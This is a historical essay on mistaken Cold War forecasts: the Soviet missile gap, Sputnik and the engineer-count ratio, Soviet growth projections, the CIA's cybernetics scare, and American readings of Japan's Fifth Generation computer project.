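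Other evidence helped explain why the sites were missing. In October 1960 a new type of missile, the successor to the SS-6, exploded at Tyuratam. Moscow announced that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the rocket forces, had died in an air crash, but American analysts noticed an unusual number of flights into the test range and gradually worked out what had happened. Once they knew the new missile existed, it was much easier to believe that the Soviet Union had skipped mass deployment of the SS-6.

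The other source was Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who had contacted the CIA and the British in August 1960. A report of 16 May 1961, written after his first meetings with case officers, recorded his view that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted the world to think he had a huge ICBM programme when he had almost nothing. Penkovsky also warned that the Soviet Union would have many missiles in time, because the state could direct millions of people to the work. He was right on both counts. But his word alone was not enough to overturn four years of estimates, and the national estimate three weeks later still put the Soviet total at 50 to 100 launchers.

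The Hyland panel met again in early September and concluded that the Soviet Union had at most 25 operational launch pads. On 21 September 1961 a new estimate made a "sharp downward revision", to between 10 and 25 launchers, and no marked increase was expected in the coming months. This was still too high. The Air Force continued to dissent, and predicted that the Soviet Union would deploy the old missile as a stopgap. Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had campaigned on the missile gap, reported in the *Washington Post* that the estimated maximum had fallen from about 200 missiles to well under 50.

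### What Kennedy knew

John F. Kennedy warned of the missile gap in the Senate in August 1958 and again as a candidate for president in 1960. Critics have since asked whether he knew the warning was wrong, but the official estimates of the time supported his claim more than Eisenhower's denials. According to the CIA review, the projection of 140 to 200 Soviet launchers for mid-1961 was substantially unchanged on election day, while the United States had planned for 65 Atlas missiles.

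Eisenhower had other grounds for confidence. In 1958 he had asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had become of the bomber gap, and Goodpaster reported that it had rested on a string of assumptions, among them the second Bison factory. Eisenhower also knew about the U-2, which he could not mention to senators. At least some senators knew that the agencies disagreed, despite Kaplan's claim that none did, because Dulles told the hearing of January 1960 that Air Force intelligence expected faster growth than he did. But the senators had little reason to suspect that the true number might be lower than every figure they had heard.

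When Kennedy asked Dulles about the missile race at a briefing in Hyannis Port in July 1960, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department. On 6 February 1961, less than three weeks after the inauguration, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told reporters that there was no missile gap. The White House disowned the remark, and Kennedy said at a press conference two days later that it was too early to judge. That month Sherman Kent, who oversaw the national estimates, drafted a note for Dulles to use in briefings. Kent wrote that the agencies had solid evidence about the missile's performance, but that the evidence on production and deployment was so fragmentary that they "would prefer to pass over it completely". They gave numbers only because the threat was too important to omit them.

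Kennedy therefore had reason to doubt the missile gap from February 1961 and had Penkovsky's report from the spring, but he did not have an agreed estimate that there was no gap until September. On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, made the new position public in a speech to business leaders. He said that after a Soviet first strike the United States could hit back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union had been able to deliver in that strike.

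In the spring of 1963 Kennedy was still trying to find out how the mistake had happened, and he asked his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, for a study. Kaplan cites a Pentagon memorandum of 31 May 1963, "But Where Did the Missile Gap Go?", for dating the 500 missiles to November 1957.

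## Sputnik, Soviet economic plans and the cybernetics scare

Much of the fear of Soviet missiles came from a satellite that Soviet scientists had been announcing for more than two years. In April 1955 a Moscow newspaper reported that the Academy of Sciences had set up a commission on space travel, with a satellite among its first tasks. On 29 July the White House announced that the United States would launch small satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme from July 1957 to the end of 1958. Four days later, at a congress in Copenhagen, the Soviet physicist Leonid Sedov told reporters that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite within about two years. Soviet delegates repeated the plan at a meeting in Barcelona in September 1956. In June 1957 the Soviet magazine *Radio* printed the frequencies on which the satellite would transmit, so that amateurs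 could listen for it.

American intelligence analysts judged that spring that the Soviet Union could put a satellite into orbit before the end of the year. The American public took little notice. The Soviet Union gave no launch date and showed nobody its rocket, and many Americans saw the country as one that copied other people's machines.

The announcements deserved more weight than most of the Soviet claims that followed. They concerned one device and a short deadline. Amateurs around the world with suitable radios could check whether the Soviets had met the deadline, so a bluff would have risked exposure.

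### What the satellite proved

On the evening of 4 October 1957, the Associated Press relayed Moscow Radio's announcement of the Sputnik launch. According to American Heritage, the next morning's *New York Times* and *Washington Post* ran the kind of headline usually reserved for events like Pearl Harbor, and *Newsweek* threw away 1.3 million covers printed for a feature on Detroit's new cars.

Sputnik weighed 184 pounds, while the American satellite planned under the Navy's Project Vanguard was to weigh about 21. A month after Sputnik, the Soviet Union launched a second satellite, which weighed more than half a ton and carried a dog. In Jervis's terms the satellites were indices, because nobody can fake an object that outside observers can track in orbit. They showed that Soviet engineers had a far more powerful rocket than any the United States had successfully flown. That rocket, the R-7,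 which American analysts called the SS-6, could also carry a nuclear warhead, as Spiked's *Sputnik* (2007) points out.

The columnist Walter Lippmann wrote that because the United States had lost the race to launch a satellite, "we are losing the race to produce ballistic missiles". Solomon quotes the line in *How Sputnik contributed to the marriage of science and weaponry*, along with a remark by the Washington hostess Perle Mesta. When an official told her that everyone would forget Sputnik in six months, she answered that in six months everyone might be dead.

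Lippmann was right about engines, but a weapon has to do several things that a satellite does not. A warhead must survive the heat of re-entry and come down near its target, and the dummy warhead in the Soviet test of August 1957 had broken up on the way down. Crews must also be able to fuel the rocket quickly and keep it ready, and this was the R-7's greatest weakness. The R-7's size was partly a sign of Soviet difficulty, because it had been built for a warhead weighing several tons, while American designers had learned to make lighter warheads that needed a much smaller missile.

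The outcome of the satellite race also reflected how much each government wanted to win. The Eisenhower administration had picked Vanguard over a proposal from the Army. In a September 1956 test, the Army's rocket flew so far that a live final stage might have put something into orbit. When Vanguard's first full launch attempt blew up on its pad in December 1957, the Army got its chance, and it had a satellite in orbit by the end of January 1958.

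According to Physics Today's *What western science owes the launch of Sputnik*, the launch caused a crisis of self-confidence in the West over the capability of its scientists and engineers. The article also quotes a remark by the historian Alex Roland and the space policy analyst John Logsdon that an American first satellite would merely have confirmed the country's reputation for technological superiority. A surprising event should change people's minds more than an expected one, but a Soviet lead in rockets did not imply a lead in other fields. A dictatorship that pours money and talent into one field can lead in it and be behind in most others, perhaps partly because of that effort.

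In the national estimate reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1959–1964*, American intelligence analysts attributed Soviet successes to generous funding, motivated scientists and above all "the concentration of effort in fields related to national power". They nevertheless thought that the Soviet Union might soon lead the world in some additional fields, and expected spectacular results in controlled nuclear fusion and the direct conversion of heat to electricity. Their forecast of more "firsts" in space came true when Yuri Gagarin orbited the earth in April 1961. They were also right about fusion, though early, since Soviet physicists took a clear lead in 1968 with the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped reactor. The state had concentrated its effort in both fields, and the forecast was much less accurate for Soviet science in general.

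### Counting Soviet engineers

Sputnik revived an older worry that the Soviet Union was training far more scientists and engineers than the United States. The figures came mainly from two Russian émigrés in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Nicholas DeWitt, at Harvard, published a long study in 1955 and another in 1961, and Alexander Korol, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published one in 1957. The CIA secretly funded both their research centres, but anyone could read the books.

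Kaiser (2012), in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, traced what became of their numbers. Both men warned that the two countries' degrees were not equivalent. Korol refused to put Soviet and American enrolments side by side, for fear of "unwarranted implications". DeWitt printed comparisons, but with lengthy cautions and an appendix on the "perplexities and pitfalls" of Soviet statistics. His totals seemed to show that the Soviet Union produced two to three times as many science and engineering graduates a year as the United States.

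In a lecture at MIT, Kaiser (2020) gave the proportions behind that ratio. The United States had three times as many full-time students in higher education as the Soviet Union. If part-time and correspondence students are added, the American advantage shrinks to four to three. Nearly three quarters of Soviet students were in scientific or technical subjects, against about a quarter of American ones. With everyone included, the technical students compare like this:

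(3 × ¾) ÷ (4 × ¼) = 2.25

That is the famous "two to three times". With full-time students only, and assuming that the same shares apply to them, the sum changes:

(1 × ¾) ÷ (3 × ¼) = 1

By this rough estimate, evening and correspondence students accounted for the entire Soviet lead. They made up a third of Soviet students in the early years and more than half by 1960. Some correspondence instructors had 80 students each, even in subjects such as organic chemistry, which the students had to learn without a laboratory.

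The categories were another problem. The figures officials and reporters cited for "engineering and applied science" covered engineering, agriculture and health in DeWitt's tables. They included agronomists and nurses but left out physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. When Kaiser removed agriculture and health and added the sciences and mathematics, the Soviet lead shrank to a tenth of its size, which he calls basically a tie. That count still includes the correspondence students. In physics, the subject that alarmed people most, DeWitt's own tables showed the United States ahead by two to one.

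All of this was published in the same books as the ratio, but the ratio was short enough for a headline. In November 1954 the *New York Times* had announced, from an early summary of DeWitt's work, that Russia was overtaking the United States in training technicians. Officials from the CIA, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission then repeated "two to three times" in speeches and testimony without the qualifications. Sceptical assessments were available. An article from ASME (1955), the American mechanical engineers' society, concluded that the Soviet Union was far less effective at scientific innovation than its numbers of scientists and engineers might suggest, though it was building a potential that might matter later.

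Sputnik then made the ratio useful to American physicists. Isidor Rabi, a Nobel laureate who had known Eisenhower at Columbia University, urged the president on 15 October 1957 to use the satellite as a pretext for training more scientists. Notes of the meeting suggest that Rabi, or at least some of his colleagues, did not believe the gap was real. Elmer Hutchisson, director of the American Institute of Physics, wrote to fellow physicists of an "almost unprecedented opportunity" to influence the public. Hans Bethe quoted the ratio in radio talks, even though he had pencilled questions on his typescript about where it came from and how it was computed.

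Kaiser compares the process to a speculative bubble, in which hype, amplification and feedback drive prices away from any estimate of value. He doesn't accuse the physicists of misconduct, since lobbying for their profession was part of their job and more money for education was hardly a bad thing. This seems fair to Bethe but rather generous to anyone who persuaded the president of a gap they doubted. Congress had the gap in mind when it passed an education act in 1958.

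The Soviet effort was nevertheless real. Kaiser finds that from 1950 to 1974 the number of physicists and mathematicians grew at nearly the same steep rate in the Soviet Union and the United States, much faster than either country's population. A claim that the Soviet Union was keeping pace would have been well founded.

### The dates for overtaking America

The Soviet economic plans were plans in the strict sense, with dates attached, whereas the satellite and the graduates already existed, or seemed to. Khrushchev presented the Seven-Year Plan to a party congress on 27 January 1959, in a report published in English as *Control Figures for the Economic Development of the U.S.S.R*. The delegates unanimously declared in the *Resolution of the Twenty-First Congress of the C.P.S.U* (1959) that the goal of building communism "is now being reached in practice". The plan called for industrial output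 to grow by 8.6 per cent a year, or about 80 per cent over the seven years.

Khrushchev had been saying that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in output per head by around 1970. In October 1961 the party wrote the date into its new Programme, with the goals of surpassing American industrial output per head by 1970 and building the material basis of a communist society by 1980.

In the national estimate quoted above, American analysts expected the Soviet Union to largely meet the Seven-Year Plan's industrial goal. They forecast that farm output would rise by about a fifth, rather than the planned 55 to 60 per cent, because earlier Soviet farm plans had failed. They thought consumption per head would rise by about 26 per cent, after rising 40 per cent in the previous seven years. This was a sensible way to read the plan, because they judged each target separately by the planners'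 record on that kind of target.

They then projected the total. Soviet gross national product (GNP), they wrote, was about 45 per cent of American GNP and would probably grow at 6 per cent a year. If the American economy grew at 3.5 to 4 per cent, the Soviet one would be about half its size by 1965. The analysts did not extend the lines to the point where they would cross, but it is easy to do. With a starting ratio of 0.45, the time to parity is:

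ln(1 ÷ 0.45) ÷ ln(1.06 ÷ 1.0375) ≈ 37 years

That gives a date of about 1996, or between the early 1990s and about 2001 depending on where American growth fell in the analysts' range. To catch up by 1970, the Soviet economy would have had to grow by more than 11 per cent a year. So even on the agencies' figures, which now look too favourable to the Soviet Union, it was nearly impossible for total Soviet output to catch up by Khrushchev's date. Catching up in output per head would have been harder still, because the Soviet Union had more people.

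Public debate focused on the narrowing gap between the Soviet and American economies. Trachtenberg (2018) collects the warnings in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War*. In 1958 Allen Dulles called Soviet economic growth part of "the most serious challenge" the country had faced in peacetime. In 1959 he told a congressional committee that if Soviet industry kept growing at 8 or 9 per cent for a decade, the gap would be "dangerously narrowed" by 1970 unless American industry sped up. The *New York Times* agreed and called rapid Soviet growth until at least 1970 "sure". In the first presidential debate of 1960, Kennedy put Soviet output at 44 per cent of America's and said he did not want to see it reach 60, 70 or 90.

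Current Soviet spending was a better reason for concern than forecasts of when the Soviet economy would overtake America's. The national estimate pointed out that the smaller Soviet economy already supported military spending about equal to America's, measured in dollars, and nearly equal total investment. A rival that devotes so much of its income to weapons and factories can be dangerous even with an economy half the size.

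In January 1964 the CIA reported that Soviet growth had fallen to less than 2.5 per cent in 1962 and 1963, from between 6 and 10 per cent in the 1950s. Bad weather and poor harvests explained much of the drop, and there was some recovery. Specialists had expected a gradual slowdown, but one wrote in 1966 that it had come suddenly, "like a horse going lame". By one estimate at the time, Soviet growth averaged about 4 per cent in the early 1960s. The American economy grew by 5.7 per cent a year in the four years after Kennedy took office, twice its rate in Eisenhower's second term. The Soviet economy thus grew about two points slower than analysts had assumed, and the American one about two points faster. These are rough figures from different calculations, but they suggest that about half of the analysts' mistake was underestimating American growth.

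The CIA estimated in 1970 that Soviet GNP had risen from about 48 per cent of the American level in 1961 to only about 51 per cent in 1969. At that pace, the Soviet Union would have caught up around 2058. In a 1984 CIA series, the ratio fell from 58 per cent in 1975 to 55 per cent in the early 1980s.

By the mid-1960s, specialists knew and newspapers reported that Soviet growth was slowing, and the CIA went on reporting lower growth in each later period. Trachtenberg shows that critics such as Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan were therefore wrong about growth when they later accused the CIA of having hugely overestimated the Soviet economy for forty years. He accepts that the CIA's estimates of the economy's size were probably too high, though by much less than Moynihan thought. The economic alarm ended after about five years because analysts used the new figures that arrived each year.

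The party quietly dropped the dates it had loudly proclaimed. Khrushchev fell from power in 1964, and his successors' new Five-Year Plan ended in 1970, a year for which the older plan had also set targets. The 1966 newspaper article *New Five Year Plan Rejection of Khrushchev’s Over-Ambitious Targets* compared the two sets of targets and concluded that the new leaders were "quietly burying" the older plan.

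### The same forecast in the textbooks

American students kept reading that the Soviet economy might overtake America's long after the CIA had lost interest in the idea. In the 1961 edition of his introductory textbook, the leading one of its time, the economist Paul Samuelson put Soviet GNP at about half of America's and suggested that it might pull ahead as early as 1984 or as late as 1997. Later editions kept the analysis and changed the dates, according to Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010).

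| Who made the forecast | When | When the Soviet Union would overtake |
|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev and the Party Programme | 1957–1961 | About 1970, in output per head |
| US intelligence agencies | 1959 estimate | No date given; about 1993–2001 at their growth rates |
| Samuelson's textbook | 1961 | 1984–1997 |
| Samuelson's textbook | 1980 | 2002–2012 |

In 1961 Samuelson put Soviet economic parity with the United States 23 to 36 years away, and in 1980 he put it 22 to 32 years away. Apart from some remarks about bad weather, he did not tell readers that the earlier forecast had failed.

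Campbell McConnell's rival textbook contradicted itself more plainly. In 1963 it put Soviet GNP at half of America's and its growth at two to three times the American rate. If the Soviet economy had grown at 6 per cent a year from then on and the American at 3 per cent, the Soviet economy would have been slightly larger by 1990. The 1990 edition still put it at half the size, although edition after edition had reported that it was growing faster.

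*Soviet growth and American textbooks* (Levy and Peart, 2011) attributes the optimism about Soviet growth partly to an assumption of efficiency. Samuelson and McConnell relied on the production possibilities frontier, a curve showing the most that an economy can produce of one thing, such as guns, for each amount of another, such as butter. If every country is on its curve, economic systems differ only in what they choose to make, and a country that chooses more machines and fewer consumer goods must grow faster. This assumption ignores waste, such as factories making machines that nobody can use.

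Political sympathy doesn't explain the error well, since Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner, who stood further to the left, avoided it. They described Soviet institutions in more detail and made fewer predictions. The diagram isn't the whole explanation either. The economist Bryan Caplan objects that a good economist can use it and still get the Soviet story right, and the CIA's analysts also used growth projections. The analysts differed mainly in having to produce a new estimate regularly for readers who would check it against the last.

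### Cybernetics in the service of communism

The Party Programme of 1961 also included cybernetics, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had proposed in 1948 as a science of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, as when a thermostat compares the temperature of a room with the setting and switches the heating on or off. Soviet critics in the early 1950s had denounced cybernetics as "a modish pseudo-science". After Stalin's death, reform-minded scientists took it up enthusiastically, and the term came to cover almost anything involving computers or mathematical models in Soviet usage.

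According to the historian Slava Gerovitch's *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009), cybernetics especially attracted Soviet scientists whose subjects Stalin's officials had suppressed, because it gave their work a respectable new name. Geneticists could work on "biological cybernetics", and mathematical economists on "economic cybernetics". An outsider counting Soviet work on cybernetics would therefore have included a good deal of ordinary science.

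In October 1961, in time for the congress that adopted the Programme, the Academy of Sciences' council on cybernetics published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*. *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* (Gerovitch, 2015) lists mathematicians, computer specialists, economists and linguists among the volume's contributors, who proposed uses for computers across science and industry. The economists imagined the whole Soviet economy as one system with feedback loops. Regional computer centres would collect data from factories and pass it up through a national network, and planners would use it to calculate the best plan. The Programme promised that computers and control systems would be "widely applied" in industry, transport, planning and accounting.

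The CIA set up a special branch under the analyst John J. Ford to study Soviet cybernetics. Another group of senior CIA researchers had already reported in August 1961 that the Soviets were ready to apply cybernetic control to "the shaping of society as a whole". Ford's task force warned that automated Soviet production might disrupt world markets. On 15 October 1962, Ford briefed Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials on the threat at Robert McNamara's house. The briefing ended when news arrived that Soviet missiles had been found in Cuba.

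Two days later, during the missile crisis, Ford sent a written summary to Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to the president. Ford wrote as a private citizen because the CIA had no official position on Soviet cybernetics. He argued that the communists had a bloc-wide programme to win the Cold War with cybernetics, while the United States had "neither a program, nor a philosophy" for doing the same. On 20 October Schlesinger passed the warning to Robert Kennedy. Schlesinger wrote that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have "a radically new production technology", with whole groups of industries run by computers that taught themselves. He concluded that "we are finished" if Americans went on neglecting cybernetics.

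Ford compared a Soviet plan with the absence of an American one. The comparison is worth little because the United States had thousands of computers at work in companies, universities and the armed forces without any national plan for them. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this point in a letter of 1 November 1962, writing that Soviet mathematical planning amounted to no more than the sum of the operations research (the mathematical study of how to run things efficiently) that American corporations were already doing. The Soviets were collecting a great deal of economic data, but nobody had worked out how to use it.

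At the end of November President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to compare the two countries' efforts. Wiesner had been a colleague of Wiener's at MIT and thought the idea of a cybernetics gap "ridiculous in the extreme". He gathered a panel that included Arrow, and it met several times in 1963. Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who took part in its work, recalled that the panel dismissed the CIA's document as "a fairy story". He added that the panel had been too honest for its own good, since a report of real danger would have brought American AI research all the money it could use. Unlike the Soviet engineers, these scientists argued against an alarm they stood to gain from.

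The panel stopped meeting after Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation, and the CIA's warnings continued. In February 1964 it sent a secret report on Soviet cybernetics to about a hundred officials. Gerovitch compares what the reports of these years described with what existed:

| CIA report | What the analysts wrote | What existed |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Architects were designing a Moscow centre for the economic network, on a site already chosen | The institute in charge had a few rooms, no computers, and no building of its own until the mid-1970s |
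| 1965 | Regional computer centres would be linked by 1967 | In 1967 the institute got its first computer, a slow and unreliable one, and put it in a local high school |
| 1966 | 350 computer centres "might become nodes" of a national system | Most centres had a single machine, and no network linked them |

The institute's first network consisted of two computers, its own and a better one in Leningrad. When Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964 to see what cybernetics had achieved, the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant.

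Gerovitch argues that the analysts mistook the enthusiasm of Soviet cyberneticians for government policy. Their inference from a Soviet plan to a Soviet lead therefore failed at the first step, which is to establish that the government intends to carry out the plan. The Programme did commit the party to using computers, but the scientists who proposed the network had no budget for it. The books, speeches and newspaper articles that impressed Washington all came from a single campaign to win that budget.

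### Why the Soviet Union never built the network

The best-known version of the network was OGAS, a Russian abbreviation for an all-state automated system of management. Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who ran the cybernetics institute in Kiev, championed it. The design had a main centre in Moscow, about 200 regional centres, and as many as 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. The national network existed only as a plan, although the Wilson Quarterly's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union* states that one "was formed" for economic data, before describing how bureaucracy frustrated it.

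The shortage of computers was a serious obstacle. All of Lithuania had nine in 1968, and organisations that had one did not want to share it. The shortage partly reflected Soviet priorities, since the country had found the money and engineers for missiles and satellites.

Politics was the larger obstacle. A system that showed planners what every factory was producing would have taken power from the ministries and managers who controlled that information. Officials rarely opposed it openly. Instead, they sent the proposals through repeated reviews and reorganised the bodies responsible until the reform stopped, which left the network without a purpose.

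The Soviet armed forces had computers and money, and were building their own network. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, an army computer specialist, proposed that military computers should also serve the civilian economy, and lost his post and his party membership for it. In the mid-1960s the economists in Moscow again asked the Defence Ministry to open its network to civilian use as well. An official told them that the ministry got all the money it asked for while the economists got nothing, and "if we cooperate, neither of us will get any money". The Soviet military computing that worried some American analysts was real, but it had little to do with a cybernetic economy.

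Glushkov took OGAS to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, in October 1970. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it, and the committee approved only a reduced version. The ministries, left to automate their own affairs, bought their own computers and built separate systems that could not exchange data.

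## Japan's Fifth Generation project and how Americans read it

Twenty years after the cybernetics scare, Americans were reading another foreign plan to change a society with computers, this one with funding, a staff and a timetable. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which many Westerners credited with organising the country's post-war growth, presented the plan for a "fifth generation" of computers at an international conference in Tokyo in October 1981. Research began in April 1982 and ended in March 1993.

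Planning had started in 1979, when a committee under Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo began discussing what computers the country would want in the 1990s. The Japan Information Processing Development Center, which ran the study for the ministry, published a summary in English (JIPDEC, 1982). Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers, later counted well over a hundred committee meetings before the end of 1981. His history appears in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993), which an American mathematician wrote from the US Navy's research office in Tokyo.

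### What the planners wanted to build

Engineers distinguished the first four generations of computers by their parts: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits, and then chips with very large numbers of circuits. Nearly all computers of the time carried out one small step after another, a design associated with the mathematician John von Neumann. The committee wanted the fifth generation to have a new design as well as new parts, with machines that carried out many steps at once and reasoned from stored knowledge.

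To get both, it chose logic programming and its main language, Prolog. Alain Colmerauer in Marseille and Robert Kowalski in London had developed this approach, in which the programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out the answer. Suppose the facts are that Hana is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, and a rule defines a grandmother as the mother of someone's father or mother. To find Yumi's grandmother, the computer applies the rule, finds that Ken is Yumi's father, and then finds that Hana is Ken's mother. Each match between a question and a rule or fact counts as roughly one logical inference. When several rules might apply, a computer with many processors can try them at the same time.

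The committee's technical goal was a prototype with about 1,000 processors that would make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second. The project's first machine, due in December 1983, was supposed to make 30,000, according to *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, a survey by Gaines, a computer scientist working in Canada. To reach the top of the range, each of the 1,000 processors had to be about 33 times as fast as the first machine. That was demanding but plausible. Furukawa later reported that the project's single processors quadrupled in speed every three years, a pace that would make them about 40 times as fast in eight years. Getting a thousand processors to work together on one problem was harder.

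The committee proposed three years of work on basic technology, four on subsystems and three on the prototype. MITI negotiated the budget with the Ministry of Finance each year, so funding for the full ten years was not guaranteed. It received about 8 billion yen for the first three years (around $35 million at the exchange rates of the time), roughly 15 per cent of what it eventually spent on the project.

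JIPDEC's summary also describes much larger hopes for fifth-generation computers. They would raise productivity in farming and services, save energy, and help Japan look after its growing number of old people. They would translate between languages and understand speech and pictures, and their intelligence would "approach that of a human being". Moto-oka predicted that "distortions in values will be eliminated". An American official at the Tokyo conference, P. J. Riganati of the National Bureau of Standards, thought the project looked like "a rather grand theme or movement".

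| What the planners described | How firm it was in 1982 | What existed when the project ended |
|---|---|---|
| A central institute, staffed by engineers on loan from companies | Opened that year with about 40 researchers | About 200 researchers, some of them foreign |
| Government money | Settled one year at a time | About 54 billion yen spent over 11 years |
| A prototype with about 1,000 processors, making 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second | A target with a number and a date | Working parallel machines, with 1 billion still a forecast |
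| Computers that understand speech, pictures and everyday language | A hope, with no standard for success | Experimental programs |
| Help with ageing, energy and low productivity | A hope for the whole economy | No fifth-generation computers in general use |

The planners wanted Japan to lead. They wrote that it need "no longer" chase more developed countries and should set itself "goals of leadership and creativity". They expected the project to help the Japanese computer industry and give the country "bargaining power", but they also wrote that Japan, as an economic power, had a duty to contribute to world research. Foreigners had heard such assurances before and could reasonably wonder which aim would take priority. At the Tokyo conference, the French mathematician J.-L. Lions asked whether a country that cooperated with Japan would receive all the results, and what would happen once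 the work came close to industrial products.

### Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, knew the plan better than most Americans. He had led much of the early work on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists to tasks such as diagnosing lung disease from instrument readings. According to Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, a short history of booms and collapses in American AI, the Japanese planners consulted Feigenbaum and other Western experts and based the project loosely on his expert systems. Feigenbaum gave an invited lecture in Tokyo in 1981 (Garvey calls it a keynote, but the programme shows that Moto-oka gave the keynote). He praised the project and called for more international collaboration. Back in the United States, he toured computer science departments at his own expense to warn about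 it.

In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007), Feigenbaum recalled seeing the plan early and wanting to write about Japan's intention "to essentially close the gap with Americans in computation", which implies that Japan was behind. The book he wrote with the science writer Pamela McCorduck, *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World* (1983), had a much more frightening message. Feigenbaum said he wanted to reach people outside computer science, including members of Congress and officials who would have to pay for AI research. He also remembered reading somewhere that "it's okay to be wrong as long as you're not boring", and credited McCorduck with keeping the book from being boring.

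The threat in the book rests on three claims, all of which Garvey sets out with quotations.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck held that computers were creating a "New Wealth of Nations" in which data, information and knowledge would matter more than material resources. They were right that computing was important, and it became an enormous industry. But they expected the money to come from the kind of knowledge contained in expert systems, and predicted that building these systems would dominate computing by the 1990s. Companies that bought expert systems were soon disappointed, and by 1986, as Garvey recounts, the critics Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus were writing that the products had not performed as promised. Japan was growing rich from cars and consumer electronics, which suggested that a country short of raw materials could also prosper by manufacturing.

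Feigenbaum and McCorduck also argued that Japan's poverty in natural resources left it no choice but "to dominate the traditional forms of the computer industry" and build a "knowledge industry" on top. JIPDEC's planners had already connected resources to computing. They had written that Japan could not feed itself or supply its own energy, that its one precious asset was its educated workforce, and that it should cultivate information as a new resource comparable to food and energy. Feigenbaum and McCorduck turned what the planners had called desirable into a necessity. Even a real necessity would show only how badly Japan wanted the result, not how likely it was to achieve it.

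From these two claims they concluded that the project was a bid to lead the knowledge industry and "thereby become the dominant industrial power in the world". This conclusion is the weakest of the three claims. The institute had about 40 researchers, a tiny part of Japan's computing effort, and no plans for commercial products. It welcomed foreign visitors, held open conferences in English and published a journal in English. The computer scientist Ehud Shapiro, who visited in 1982, wrote in his trip report, *The fifth generation project*, that Japan wanted to answer the accusation that it used other countries' knowledge and contributed none, so it would do original research and share the results. If the government had expected the institute to win Japan a world industry, it would have had good reason to share less.

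Garvey goes a little too far in the other direction by calling the project no threat. Gaines offers a plausible commercial motive for it. Chip makers were heading for more capacity than professional customers could use, and only household consumers could absorb the surplus. Households would buy computers only if they were much easier to use, so the industry needed speech recognition, natural language and AI. This is Gaines's reconstruction, not something the planners wrote, but they did expect Japanese companies to benefit eventually. But Japan would have dominated only if the research had succeeded, companies had turned it into products, and American firms had failed to keep up.

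Feigenbaum and McCorduck treated the last stage as nearly certain unless Washington acted, and warned that the United States might otherwise become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They called for a large, concentrated American project and said that national defence required it. *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), a passage reprinted in the magazine *Creative Computing*, cites the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu on the value of knowledge in war.

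### Japan's record, and which part of it mattered

The alarm was reasonable in one respect, because Japan had recently done what it said it would do in other industries. It had taken the lead in making cars, and its firms were beating American ones in memory chips after a research programme sponsored by MITI. Gaines observed that people found the ministry's plans credible because of that record. In the earlier calculation, a Japanese plan therefore deserved a higher starting probability than a Soviet one.

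It was hard to decide which part of Japan's record to judge the Fifth Generation project by. Cusumano (1989) found in an MIT working paper, *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology*, that government-backed projects had helped Japanese firms with computer hardware, especially chips, but that most of those in software had led to embarrassing failures. A joint company that began in 1966 with 200 engineers was supposed to create a common language for Japan's incompatible computers, but it had not done so when the ministry dissolved it in 1972. In the 1970s a government agency spent 10 billion yen on ready-made programs that few customers wanted. A later project had 7.5 billion yen to build an automated "software factory" and produced about 20 tools, most of which suited a way of programming that was already going out of use.

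Cusumano describes five software projects that had ended by 1981, of which only one, on recognising written characters, had much success. This poor record was more relevant to the Fifth Generation project than the record in cars and memory chips, because the project needed advances in software at least as much as in chips. Cusumano was writing six years after the book came out, and most Americans in 1983 would have had trouble assembling the same list. But cars and memory chips already existed when Japanese firms learned to make them better and more cheaply, whereas in 1982 no country knew how to make a computer that could reason like a person.

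Gaines complained that much of the press added to the confusion by treating the Fifth Generation and a separate MITI project as one. The other project, an eight-year effort begun in January 1982, aimed to build a very fast supercomputer for scientific calculation, which would have competed directly with American machines. Readers of that coverage would have associated the supercomputer's clear commercial threat with the Fifth Generation, whose ambitions were vaguer.

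### McCarthy and Weizenbaum

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, worked on giving computers common sense, meaning the everyday knowledge that people rarely bother to state. The Japanese planners needed this for their larger goals. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), written for the magazine *Reason*, McCarthy recalled asking on a visit to the Japanese institute who was working on it and being told "no-one".

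McCarthy divided the project into two parts. He called building parallel machines for logic programming "a straightforward engineering task" and had little doubt that the Japanese would manage it. Shifting the main use of computers to intelligent reasoning depended on scientific discoveries, which nobody could schedule, and he doubted that engineers under 35, on three-year loans from computer companies, were the right people to make them. Both forecasts came true, and his approach was much better than accepting or dismissing the whole plan. McCarthy had some stake in the matter, since he had invented Lisp, the language most American AI researchers used. Feigenbaum later said that the Japanese had deliberately avoided Lisp so that nobody would accuse them of imitating Americans again.

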